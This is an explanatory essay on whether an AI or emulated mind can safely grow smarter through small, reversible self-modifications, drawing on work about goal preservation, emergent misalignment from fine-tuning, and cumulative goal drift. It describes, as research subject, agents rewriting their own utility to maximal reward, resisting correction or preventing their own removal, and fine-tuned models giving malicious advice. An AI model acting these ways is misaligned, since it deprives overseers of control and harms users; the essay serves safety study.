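# Changing a mind in small, reversible steps: whether it is a safe route to greater intelligence or meets one dangerous jump

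## The proposal and the argument for it

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an AI system, or an emulated brain (a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain). An agent that could change how it thinks might make itself more intelligent, which would help it achieve almost any goal. But the change might also alter its goals. The agent would then use its greater intelligence to pursue the new goals instead of the ones that prompted the change.

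One proposed safeguard is to make only small changes, test each of them, and undo any that go wrong. The main doubt is whether reaching much greater intelligence requires a jump that no series of small changes can replace.

### Goals, and why an agent would protect them

A *self-modification* is a change that an agent makes, or has others make, to its own code, weights, brain or way of reasoning. (Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour.) *Self-improvement* is self-modification meant to make the agent more capable. The *successor* is the agent that exists afterwards, either the old one altered or a new system that replaces it. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) sorts the possible changes by level: hardware, learning, code and the goal system.

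Self-improvement becomes recursive when each improvement makes the agent better at finding the next. People have not managed this yet. *Recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that humanity has advanced by handing down knowledge and infrastructure, while the hardware of the human brain is the same as it was fifty thousand years ago.

An agent's final goals are the ones it pursues for their own sake, not as means to other goals. They are the goals at stake here, since any sensible agent revises its means as it learns. A successor is *aligned* with its predecessor if it pursues the predecessor's final goals, and an AI system is aligned with its developers if it pursues what they intend. Intelligence guarantees neither kind of alignment. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting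 means to ends, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. On that view, a much smarter successor could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

Bostrom also explains that many agents would want to be smarter because better reasoning leads to better decisions on any subject. But he adds that intelligence has drawbacks, and that an agent with good advisers may not need much of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Many agents would still have an incentive to become smarter, and it could be enormous for one with very large ambitions and a chance of getting far ahead of everyone else.

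The case for protecting goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several "drives", or tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will show unless its designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving itself and protecting its goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the reasoning. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a faster algorithm helps it forever, while a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro imagines a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, turning an agent that loves books into one that wants to burn them. The altered agent would work against the original goal rather than just neglect it. An agent therefore has reason to study itself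 in detail and clarify its goals before it changes anything.

(All this talk of what an AI system "wants" can be read as shorthand. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose essay on AI self-improvement comes up below, notes that his argument needs only that such systems act as if they had wants and fears.)

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds only under certain conditions. Their agent has a utility function *u*, which scores what has happened so far between 0 and 1, and a policy, which picks the next action. An action can also replace the policy or the utility function with another. The agent ranks its options by a sum:

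value of an action = expected [ *u*(what happens next) + γ × value of everything after that ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The formula leaves open which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to be acting in it.

An agent that scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then does best by rewriting *u* so that every outcome scores 1. This gives it the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, types in a command that sets its own utility to 1, and has no further reason to play chess. A different agent might score the future with its present utility function but predict it as though it would keep following its present policy however it modified itself. Harmful and harmless modifications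 then look equally good to it, and it may wreck itself by accident.

An agent is safe in the paper's sense only if it avoids both mistakes, which means judging the future by its present goals and correctly predicting how its altered self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy such an agent adopts will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof takes one modification at a time. An agent whose policy is optimal by the original goals will not hand control to a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, because handing over would itself be a worse action. The successor is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next modification.

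The chain holds because the agent in the theorem knows exactly what every modification would do to it and never misjudges its options. Everitt and colleagues say the first of these assumptions is the one to relax next. A real agent would have to find out what a modification does, probably by trying it, which is the reason for taking small steps.

Their result also implies that if the original utility function was a mistake, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets itself be corrected, restored to an earlier version or shut down, and goal preservation by itself tends to make an agent less corrigible.

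An agent would sometimes change its final goals on purpose. Omohundro lists three such cases: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, one so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, and a situation in which visibly adopting a taste for retaliation deters enemies. Bostrom adds the case of an agent that wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. He also observes that people often let their values shift without much distress. Someone may decide to have a child without especially liking children, expecting to come to love this one for its own sake. *Goal drift*, the movement of an agent's goals away from those it started with, is therefore not always a loss from a person's own point of view. A person checking for it would have to distinguish welcome drift from unwelcome drift.

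### Where the proposal comes from

The strategy of small steps appears in plain form in the online discussion of Salib's essay, which argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. One commenter asks why an AI would need to build a separate and possibly hostile successor at all. It could improve itself directly, with more training data, altered weights or more hardware. If it made the changes incrementally, it could keep assessing whether its values had survived, and with routine backups it could revert any change that went wrong. (The commenter writes of backing up training data. Undoing a change would take a saved copy of the agent itself.)

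Another commenter points out that people already improve their own thinking with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, mostly without disaster. The commenter then imagines being an upload, or emulated brain. Adding faster processors and more memory would be an easy decision. Changing the core algorithms of thought would be a harder one, but the upload could first get a long way by grafting on a calculator or a search engine. Deeper changes might then be safer to attempt, because the upload would have learned from a run of small experiments and would be smarter, perhaps smart enough to prove that a more fundamental change was safe.

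This second version is more ambitious. The first relies on testing and backups to guard against a bad change. The second adds that early gains make the agent better at testing, so its ability to check changes grows along with their risk.

A third participant in the discussion thinks that easy additions might be enough to take an AI well above human level without a misalignment catastrophe. The commenter lists better models of the world, more copies, better processors and narrow AI systems that serve as "fingers".

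None of these comments is a worked-out theory. Bukatin (2024) gives a more general version of the intuition in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*. He conjectures that invariants, the properties that survive a system's changes to itself, are probably easier to maintain when change is gradual and continuous, especially if the system can control the rate of the most disruptive changes.

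### An agent changing itself, and developers changing an AI

In the comments, the agent modifies and inspects itself. AI companies follow a related strategy in which people do both, building a system, studying it, and then building a somewhat more capable one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposes deploying less powerful versions of AGI first, and continuing to learn and adapt, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems, which resembles one commenter's hope that a smarter upload could verify deeper changes.

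The difference matters mainly because it changes who judges the result and whose goals count. An upload that modifies itself wants to keep its own goals, and it has privileged but possibly unreliable access to them. Developers want the system to keep the goals they intended, and they must infer from its behaviour and internals whether it has. They also depend on the system being corrigible, whereas an upload that reverts itself needs only its own consent, at least until the modification has changed what it would consent to.

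Much of the dispute applies to both cases. Whether the path to strong intelligence divides into small steps depends on minds and how people or machines build them, not on who makes the changes. The same goes for how small errors accumulate and whether some harms are beyond repair. Whether a mind can vouch for a smarter version of itself is a question that arises first for the self-modifying agent, but developers face it too once they let one AI system check the next.

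That overlap is growing. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that AI systems can already optimise small parts of their own software, such as code that controls how quickly a model trains, but that none can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. In a 2026 statement, OpenAI anticipates systems that increasingly drive their own development. If that happens, it could become hard to distinguish developers changing an AI version by version from an AI changing itself.

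### The argument in four premises

In this argument, a *step* is one modification that the agent or its developers make and judge as a unit before making the next. The *gate* is whatever decides whether to accept a step, such as a battery of tests, a mathematical proof, a human reviewer or another AI system. *Rollback* means restoring an earlier saved version of the agent. *Strong intelligence* means capability far beyond any human's.

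1. The path from present intelligence to strong intelligence divides into small steps.
2. Small steps do not add up to a large change that nobody notices.
3. The agent or its developers can undo a bad step before it does lasting harm.
4. The gate judges each step reliably.

Therefore an agent can reach strong intelligence without ever taking one dangerous gamble.

Premise 1 provides the route, and the other three address ways it could go wrong. A step that does visible damage is rejected when tested (premise 4). A step whose damage shows only later has to be reversed (premise 3). If each step shifts the agent's goals too slightly for any test to detect, premise 2 rules out a complete change of goals after a thousand steps.

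Premise 2 requires small gains in capability to add up without small losses of the original goals adding up in the same way. If the gains did not add up, the agent would never become strongly intelligent. Turchin expects that they will, arguing that small optimisations at different levels, together with the power of learning, could produce a mild form of superintelligence even without recursion. Anyone who defends the argument must therefore explain why capability accumulates over many steps and goal drift does not, or how the agent would notice the drift in time.

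Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other. A saved copy is useless to an agent that never finds out it has gone wrong, so rollback needs some kind of judge, even a late one. Rollback also lowers the standard the judge has to meet. The judge can occasionally approve a bad step, as long as someone catches the fault while it is still possible to go back.

### The worry about a jump

The most direct objection denies premise 1. Strong intelligence may require, at some point, a *discontinuity*, a change with no intermediate stage that anyone could build and examine. A change can be fast without being discontinuous. A system might pass through a hundred examinable stages in a week, and someone could in principle stop it at any of them. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a web summary of a Google DeepMind safety report, makes this distinction. The report assumes that general AI capability will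 not make large discontinuous jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow continuously, but it allows that progress could accelerate so drastically that people would have very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* shows how much the argument depends on premise 1. The company writes that it once saw the arrival of AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrived in a single moment, people could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known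 for its pessimism about AI, replied with *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which calls the messaging about pace confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean.

A discontinuity would also weaken other parts of the argument, including the case for relying on the gate. The *capability gap* of a step is how much more capable the successor is than whoever must judge it. Small steps keep this gap small, which is a large part of the reason for thinking that the judge can assess the successor. After a jump, the judge would face a successor far more capable than itself and would have no experience of anything in between, so premise 4 would lose much of its support.

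Rollback could also fail, for a related reason. There is presumably a *critical threshold*, a level of capability at which a misaligned agent could do irreversible harm. An agent that improves in small steps has a chance to find its mistakes while it is still below that level. A jump could take it from well below the threshold to well above it in one modification, so a mistake might first become evident when the successor could already prevent its own removal. The successor might well want to prevent it, because, as Salib replied to the commenter who had suggested backups, a successor with new goals has no wish to return to the old ones. Everything would then depend on one step, which is the risk that the strategy was meant to avoid.

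Premises 3 and 4 could also fail on a smooth path. If there is a critical threshold, some step will be the first to cross it, however small the steps are. The agent that takes that step will have passed its tests only at levels where failure was survivable.

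## What makes a change to a mind small

The argument asks for small steps without saying what to measure. There are at least four candidates:

- *Mechanism*: how much of the code, the weights or the brain a step alters.
- *Behaviour*: how differently the successor acts from its predecessor, over some range of situations.
- *Capability*: how much more, or less, the successor can do.
- *Goals*: how far the successor's final goals have moved.

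Mechanism is the easiest to measure, since anyone with access can count altered lines or weights. Measuring behaviour means choosing which situations to look at, and the answer depends on the choice. Goals are the hardest. One way to define their movement borrows the utility function *u* from Everitt and colleagues. It isn't enough to check whether the successor scores lower by *u* than its predecessor did, because a much more capable successor could score higher while neglecting part of what *u* rewards. A better comparison is with an imaginary agent that has the successor's capability and the original goals:

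movement of goals = best expected score by *u* at this capability − successor's expected score by *u*

The result is zero if the successor uses all its capability for the old goals. Nobody can calculate this for a real mind, but the formula shows why the same shift in goals can do more harm in a more capable agent. A clerk who cares slightly too little about safety does less damage than a plant director with the same attitude.

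A change to a mind can be small by one measure and large by another. Translating a program into a different programming language alters every line but may not change its behaviour at all. Reversing one sign in a utility function alters a single character, but the resulting agent works against everything it used to want, as skilfully as before. An AI system that obtains the password to a large bank account can do far more than it could a minute earlier, although its code and goals are the same.

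A change to a mind's goals may also leave its behaviour the same. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest took one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had apparently come to value keys for themselves. In the original environment, replacing an agent that valued opened chests with one that valued keys would have made no visible difference.

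### Brains whose parts fit one another

In *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the effects of small changes to a human brain are especially hard to keep small. Evolution has tested brains over thousands of generations, but this makes them robust only to the conditions that occurred during that time. Each part of the brain evolved in an environment made up largely of the other parts. If one part changes, even in a way that looks like a clear improvement, the others have to work in conditions they never evolved for.

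He imagines improving a mind by enlarging its frontal cortex. This region grew relative to the rest of the brain as modern humans evolved, so enlarging it further might look like the next step. As a warning, he cites Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of part of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. They often speak early and in complex sentences, but they may never learn basic arithmetic, and they have trouble with simple problems about shapes.

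Yudkowsky takes his explanation from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. In these brains, the back of the cortex is smaller than usual but the frontal lobes are not, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, carry more weight than they should. A change in proportions is enough to alter what a person attends to and enjoys, even if no part grows.

His other example is psychosis. An imbalance in neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, can leave a student convinced that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. Yudkowsky stresses that the imbalance must be slight, since researchers with brain scanners still struggle to find it.

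He then asks what happens to someone who makes one change after another. Even if the first works, the second may not, and four may not work together. By the fifth, the brain is already well outside its normal range, and the person might discover only at the sixth that the first five had used up its tolerance. If that is right, a step has no fixed size, because a change that an unmodified brain would absorb could ruin one that has already been changed five times.

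Much of the neuroscience here is conjecture. Yudkowsky took the main hypotheses about psychosis from Wikipedia and calls his own suggestion about modern diets random. He says only that "perhaps" strong frontal signals give people with Williams syndrome extra practice at language. A reader who defended this idea in the comments could cite no source for it and agreed that it did not explain the missing fear of strangers. An imbalance that is hard to find may not be slight, since the scans may be bad at detecting it. The essay also offers no measurement of a tolerance that successive changes use up. It still supports the more modest claims that lack of sleep can bring on psychosis, whatever the mechanism, and that in an organ with so many interdependent parts, the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

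The essay also cites Bostrom's rule of thumb that if a natural mutation could easily have produced an enhancement, it is worth asking why evolution has not already done so. For example, a drug that raises levels of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine may improve memory, but the brain could presumably have made more acetylcholine by itself, so the drug may have a hidden drawback.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could find a gradual path to greater intelligence unaided, though he does not deny that one exists. They would be changing a brain they did not fully understand, sometimes restoring an earlier copy, and hoping to become good at modifying themselves before the damage became too great. He contrasts this with a modular, cleanly designed AI, which could make a billion upgrades in sequence with a guarantee that each was correct. Such an AI might later guide human enhancement, changing one thing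 in a brain while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. But building it would take extremely precise knowledge, and he grants that trial and error has some chance of working without such knowledge.

Developers train the neural networks in today's AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and Salib points out that any goals that emerge are scattered across billions of weights. In that respect, a language model is closer to a brain than to the clean design Yudkowsky had in mind.

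### Speed, copies, memory and tools

The commenters who proposed small steps hoped to get a long way by adding faster processors, extra copies, more memory and external tools, which leave the core of the mind unchanged. Some of these additions alter almost nothing in the mechanism of thought but can still be large steps on other measures.

An AI that runs a million exact duplicates of itself has not changed its code, and each duplicate has the original's goals. Salib still sees two difficulties. Large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that do not match their members' goals. A goal may also refer to whoever holds it. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, its duplicate will want to maximise the metal that the duplicate bends, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what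 it does itself. That inference is uncertain, because a system rewarded for the paper clips it makes might come to value paper clips no matter who makes them. Salib himself stresses that learned goals can differ from the ones that training rewards.

Making a mind faster seems safer still, but Salib doubts that even this would leave its priorities unchanged. He calls better hardware a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement, partly because the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to explain why priorities might change. A brain emulation running at very high speed would face different opportunity costs from the person it copied, would need different methods to solve problems well, and would have difficulty dealing with objects in the slow world around it.

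To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a friend's one-minute pause lasts almost seventeen hours, and a next-day parcel takes more than two and a half years to arrive. The emulation has good reason to stop waiting for friends and parcels, although its algorithms are the same as before. This is a change in means rather than final goals, since it could love its friends as much as ever and rarely speak to them. Its final goals might change too, though this is a guess, because a person who lived a thousand years of mostly solitary thought per calendar year might not keep the same ones.

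How much added memory changes a mind depends largely on where the memory is stored. A searchable diary adds capability without altering the mind's own recall. Making the mind itself forget less would be a larger change, since forgetting helps people let go of grudges and generalise from cases. Tools are usually easy to reverse because their owner can stop using them. But not every tool is a small change, since the category includes both a pocket calculator and a laboratory that synthesises any molecule on request. Acquiring such a laboratory could move an agent much closer to the critical threshold, even if the agent had moved no closer to a bad goal.

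### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models now address the same question. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on matched control data did not give such answers.

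Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it extended well beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models on these answers, tested them on 44 unrelated prompts, and counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

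The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a replication in which fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and cut its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2.

The training step had its largest effect on behaviour that no one had trained. A developer describing the step in ordinary terms would still call it minor, saying that the model now gives worse financial advice.

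### How little has to change, and how suddenly

The change can be small in mechanism too. Many of these experiments use a *low-rank adapter*, which leaves a model's original weights frozen and adds a correction to them:

new weights = *W* + scale × *B* × *A*

Here *W* is a grid of original weights, and *B* and *A* are two thin grids that training fills in. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest possible, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so training sets only 10,000 numbers. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did so again in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights. However, the rank-1 runs used a scaling factor of 256, so the change was not necessarily small in strength. Even when we judge size only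 by mechanism, the result can depend on whether we count the numbers trained or measure the strength of their effect.

Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states during training. If so, a developer training in small steps might stop just before the transition and find nothing wrong. Rao and colleagues looked for the transition by saving the adapter every five training steps and comparing the direction it had been moving with the direction it moved next. They saw one spike, around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases of training. Misaligned answers became common soon after the harmful training began, but no internal turning point reliably signaled the increase.

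Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss, a measure of how badly the model still fits its training examples. In most cases misalignment rose smoothly, roughly logarithmically, as the loss fell. They also tried several schedules for varying the speed of learning, hoping to find a version of the model that had learned the bad financial advice but behaved well elsewhere. No schedule gave a meaningful advantage.

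This evidence suggests that the shift is fast but continuous, at least in the models these two groups studied. A change that is smooth when plotted against loss can still happen mostly within a few training steps if the loss drops quickly. But intermediate versions exist, and someone could examine them, though they would have to ask about something other than finance.

### Why a small push goes so far

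Wang and colleagues think the model already contains the character that fine-tuning brings out. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million in this case, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. One stood out, which they named the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Because a score carries so little information, this result suggests that the model isn't learning the character from scratch.

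Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active, and that restoring them can realign the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) locates part of the effect in a sparse set of weights that different harmful subjects share. Removing those weights before fine-tuning reduced the misalignment in all three subjects tested.

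These accounts are compatible, and they explain why the measures disagree. If earlier training has already built a villainous character into the model, a very small change to the weights can bring it out.

How often this would happen in ordinary development is unclear. Vetter and colleagues found that the human-written villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment, although artificial questions and answers based on them did. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment with human-written data only when the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one slightly incoherent. But Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment even with the most upvoted answers, and more with the most downvoted.

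The damage was also easy to repair in some experiments. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues at first needed only 40, and their repaired model resisted further harmful training. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once they matched the lengths. All these tests measure answers to questions. A model that recommends robbing a bank has changed its behaviour a great deal, but it does not necessarily have a new final goal.

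### Additions on probation

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes building AI systems for which small changes really are small. Such a system stores everything it knows in *granules*, tiny pieces of knowledge for predicting what will happen or working out how to bring something about. It learns by adding granules, deleting those that perform badly and compressing those that prove reliable.

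A new granule starts with very low confidence. It can make predictions, but it can't affect the system's outward behaviour until enough of them have come true. If they don't, the system eventually deletes it. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, says changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system then doesn't need proof in advance that a change is good, because it can judge the change by experience.

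It is not enough for a change to be fine-grained, additive and revertible. A rank-1 adapter for a language model is all three, since it leaves the original weights untouched and anyone can remove it, yet it still produced emergent misalignment. It lacks a probation period, because it influences every answer from the moment it is attached.

Probation tests whether a granule predicts well, but good predictions are as useful to an agent with bad goals as to one with good goals. Steunebrink and colleagues recognise this. They distinguish a change that leaves existing knowledge intact from one that leads to no forbidden actions, and they rely on separate safeguards to prevent forbidden actions. People set the system's basic goals and constraints and can revise them, and the system cannot rewrite the part that generates its subgoals. In Steunebrink's slides *About Understanding and Values*, the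 system also cannot modify the controller that turns knowledge and goals into action. As the system grows, people repeatedly test it in situations where it can complete a task only by coming close to breaking a constraint.

The design is therefore meant to let capability grow while goals stay fixed. It assumes a world that is not too deceptive, and it cannot rule out that a capable system would tamper with its own hardware. A working prototype called AERA exists, but the 2016 paper reports no experiments, and nobody has shown that the approach scales to abilities close to those of current language models. Even in principle, adding a granule that is harmless alone might complete a harmful plan formed by a hundred earlier ones. This is another form of Yudkowsky's worry about the sixth change.

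### A definition that the strategy can use

A step is small if the agent or its developers have measured its effect on whatever they need to protect and found that it makes little difference. Counting the altered weights can't replace that measurement. They have to measure how much the goals changed to preserve them, and how much more capable the successor is to make sure the judge can still evaluate it.

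Nobody can read final goals directly, so developers have to infer changes in them from indirect evidence. Behaviour is more informative in situations where the old goals and the likely wrong ones would lead to different actions, as when there are more keys than chests. Internal features can also give early warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their test questions revealed any misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and that a low rate can conceal a large shift in one kind of behaviour. A developer who relied on that rate alone could therefore accept a large step, believing it was small.

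## How many small changes add up

A hundred steps in the same direction can each be small by every measure that matters. Premise 2 of the argument is that such steps do not add up to a large change without anyone noticing. The best-known reason to doubt this premise is a thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

In a thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives. He might take five such pills if 95 per cent of his original reluctance is the lowest level at which he can be sure of staying peaceful.

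But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95. He cares slightly less about pacifism, and a drop to 90 looks to him much as the drop to 95 looked to the original. If every version accepts a loss of five points from its own level, but no more, the levels run 100, 95, 90, 85 and so on. After ten rounds Gandhi has taken fifty pills and is at 50, and after twenty he has no reluctance left, although the original would have stopped at 95.

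Gandhi could avoid all this by refusing the first pill, but it seems a waste to turn down a million dollars over a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he instead commit to a limit. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is a *Schelling point*, a more or less arbitrary line that holds because everyone involved treats it as special. Gandhi has to set it in advance, because once he is down to 95, he would rather set it at 90.

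Alexander gives the more familiar example of a man playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and the same is true at ten past. If he decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he can instead see the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing until dawn.

Perfect foresight would also save Gandhi, without any oath. Suppose every version knows exactly what later versions will do, and refuses a pill if taking it would eventually leave him more than five points below his present level. A Gandhi at 5 will go down to 0, since that is a drop of only five points. A Gandhi at 6 will refuse the next pill, because it would lead to a drop of six. A Gandhi at 11 will therefore go down to 6 and stop there, while a Gandhi at 12 will refuse. The same pattern gives a stopping place every six points up to 96,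 so the original Gandhi, at 100, takes four pills and stops. But if the Gandhi at 96 wrongly expects his successor to stop at 95, he takes the fifth pill and ends up at 90.

### The same slide in an AI

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, an online essay from 2018, applies the idea to an AI that improves itself. A *Schelling shift* happens when an agent changes one of its own parameters without foreseeing that the change will make its next version more willing to change the same parameter again. In the essay's example, an AI spends a lot of time checking whether its decisions could hurt anyone. It could decide faster if it were a little less reluctant to hurt people, and it is certain that a version with 95 per cent of its reluctance would still never hurt anyone, so it makes the change. The next version reasons the same way and reduces its reluctance by another 5 per cent, to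 90.25 per cent of the original. At that rate, about 60 per cent would remain after ten rounds.

To predict such a shift, the agent has to know how a parameter affects its willingness to alter that parameter, and know this about a mind smarter than its own. The shift may come ten modifications later, so a rule against changing the same thing twice in a row would not prevent it. It may also have no visible effect for a long time. In the essay's example, an AI gives brain chemistry slightly more weight in its idea of human well-being, then slightly more again, and does nothing wrong until it becomes able to drug all of humanity into permanent euphoria.

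One reader of the essay thought the problem would mostly take care of itself, because almost any AI would want to avoid such drift. The reader made an exception for an AI that starts far below human ability and improves itself from there, but saw no reason for even that AI to change its values if it only wanted to run faster. The author replied that an AI of about human intelligence might wrongly believe a slight adjustment was safe, and that developers in a race might let it take the risk. The reply seems right to me but incomplete. Wanting to keep its goals doesn't protect an AI that lacks the skill to do so, but the essay doesn't say how much skill it needs.

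### What a small error can cost

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification can be harmless, but their proof applies to a perfectly rational agent and covers only the situations that the agent actually gets into. A later policy might prescribe bad actions in situations that the agent never reaches.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly less than perfect. They kept the same model, in which each step counts for γ times as much as the one before it and the most an agent can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its expected total falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount, ε. After *t* steps in which it may modify itself, the expected loss can be as large as this:

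largest loss at step *t* = min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The loss is the gap between what the original policy could still achieve from step *t* onwards and what the current one will achieve, both scored by the original utility function. The second term caps the loss, since the agent can't lose more than everything.

The first term grows because of discounting. When the agent makes its first decision, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may overlook losses worth up to ε by that reckoning, so δ itself can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). A distant disaster looks tiny at the beginning and is full-sized when it arrives. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows as follows:

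| Step | Largest possible loss | Share of the maximum (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 31 | 0.24 | 2.4% |
| 51 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

If the agent is more patient (γ = 0.99) and the initial error is the same share of the maximum, the bound doesn't reach its ceiling until about step 689.

Tětek and colleagues also built an example that comes close to the bound, using a chain of policies in which each hands over to the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies act perfectly and all the later ones act as badly as possible. The collapse is so far from step 1 that it lowers the expected reward calculated there by less than 0.01. Someone watching the agent's behaviour would see nothing wrong for 66 steps, after which the agent would receive no further reward.

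Unlike Gandhi, whose values change a little with every pill, the agent in this example behaves flawlessly until it collapses. The calculated loss grows before then only because the collapse is getting nearer. The theorem requires only the first version to be nearly optimal. If every later version also came within ε of the best by the original utility function, the loss could never exceed ε, by definition.

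The result is a worst case, so a slightly irrational agent need not do this badly. It assumes that the agent can make any modification at any step and that nobody outside can correct it. It also assumes a fixed cap on the agent's error, whereas a real agent would presumably make many small errors and a few large ones. An agent that cared only about its discounted total would still lose at most ε by that measure. The growth matters to people who care about the distant future for its own sake and used discounting because it made the calculations manageable.

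Errors of knowledge alone do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the best option according to its beliefs, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10. This limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because the agent never hands over to a successor that looks worse under its slightly mistaken utility function. If its utility function is right but its probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65, which is large for such a small error but also doesn't grow with time.

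Real agents make mistakes of both kinds. Knowing this might not help them much because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, an agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how fast any actual agent will drift.

### Drift in agents that learn from their own work

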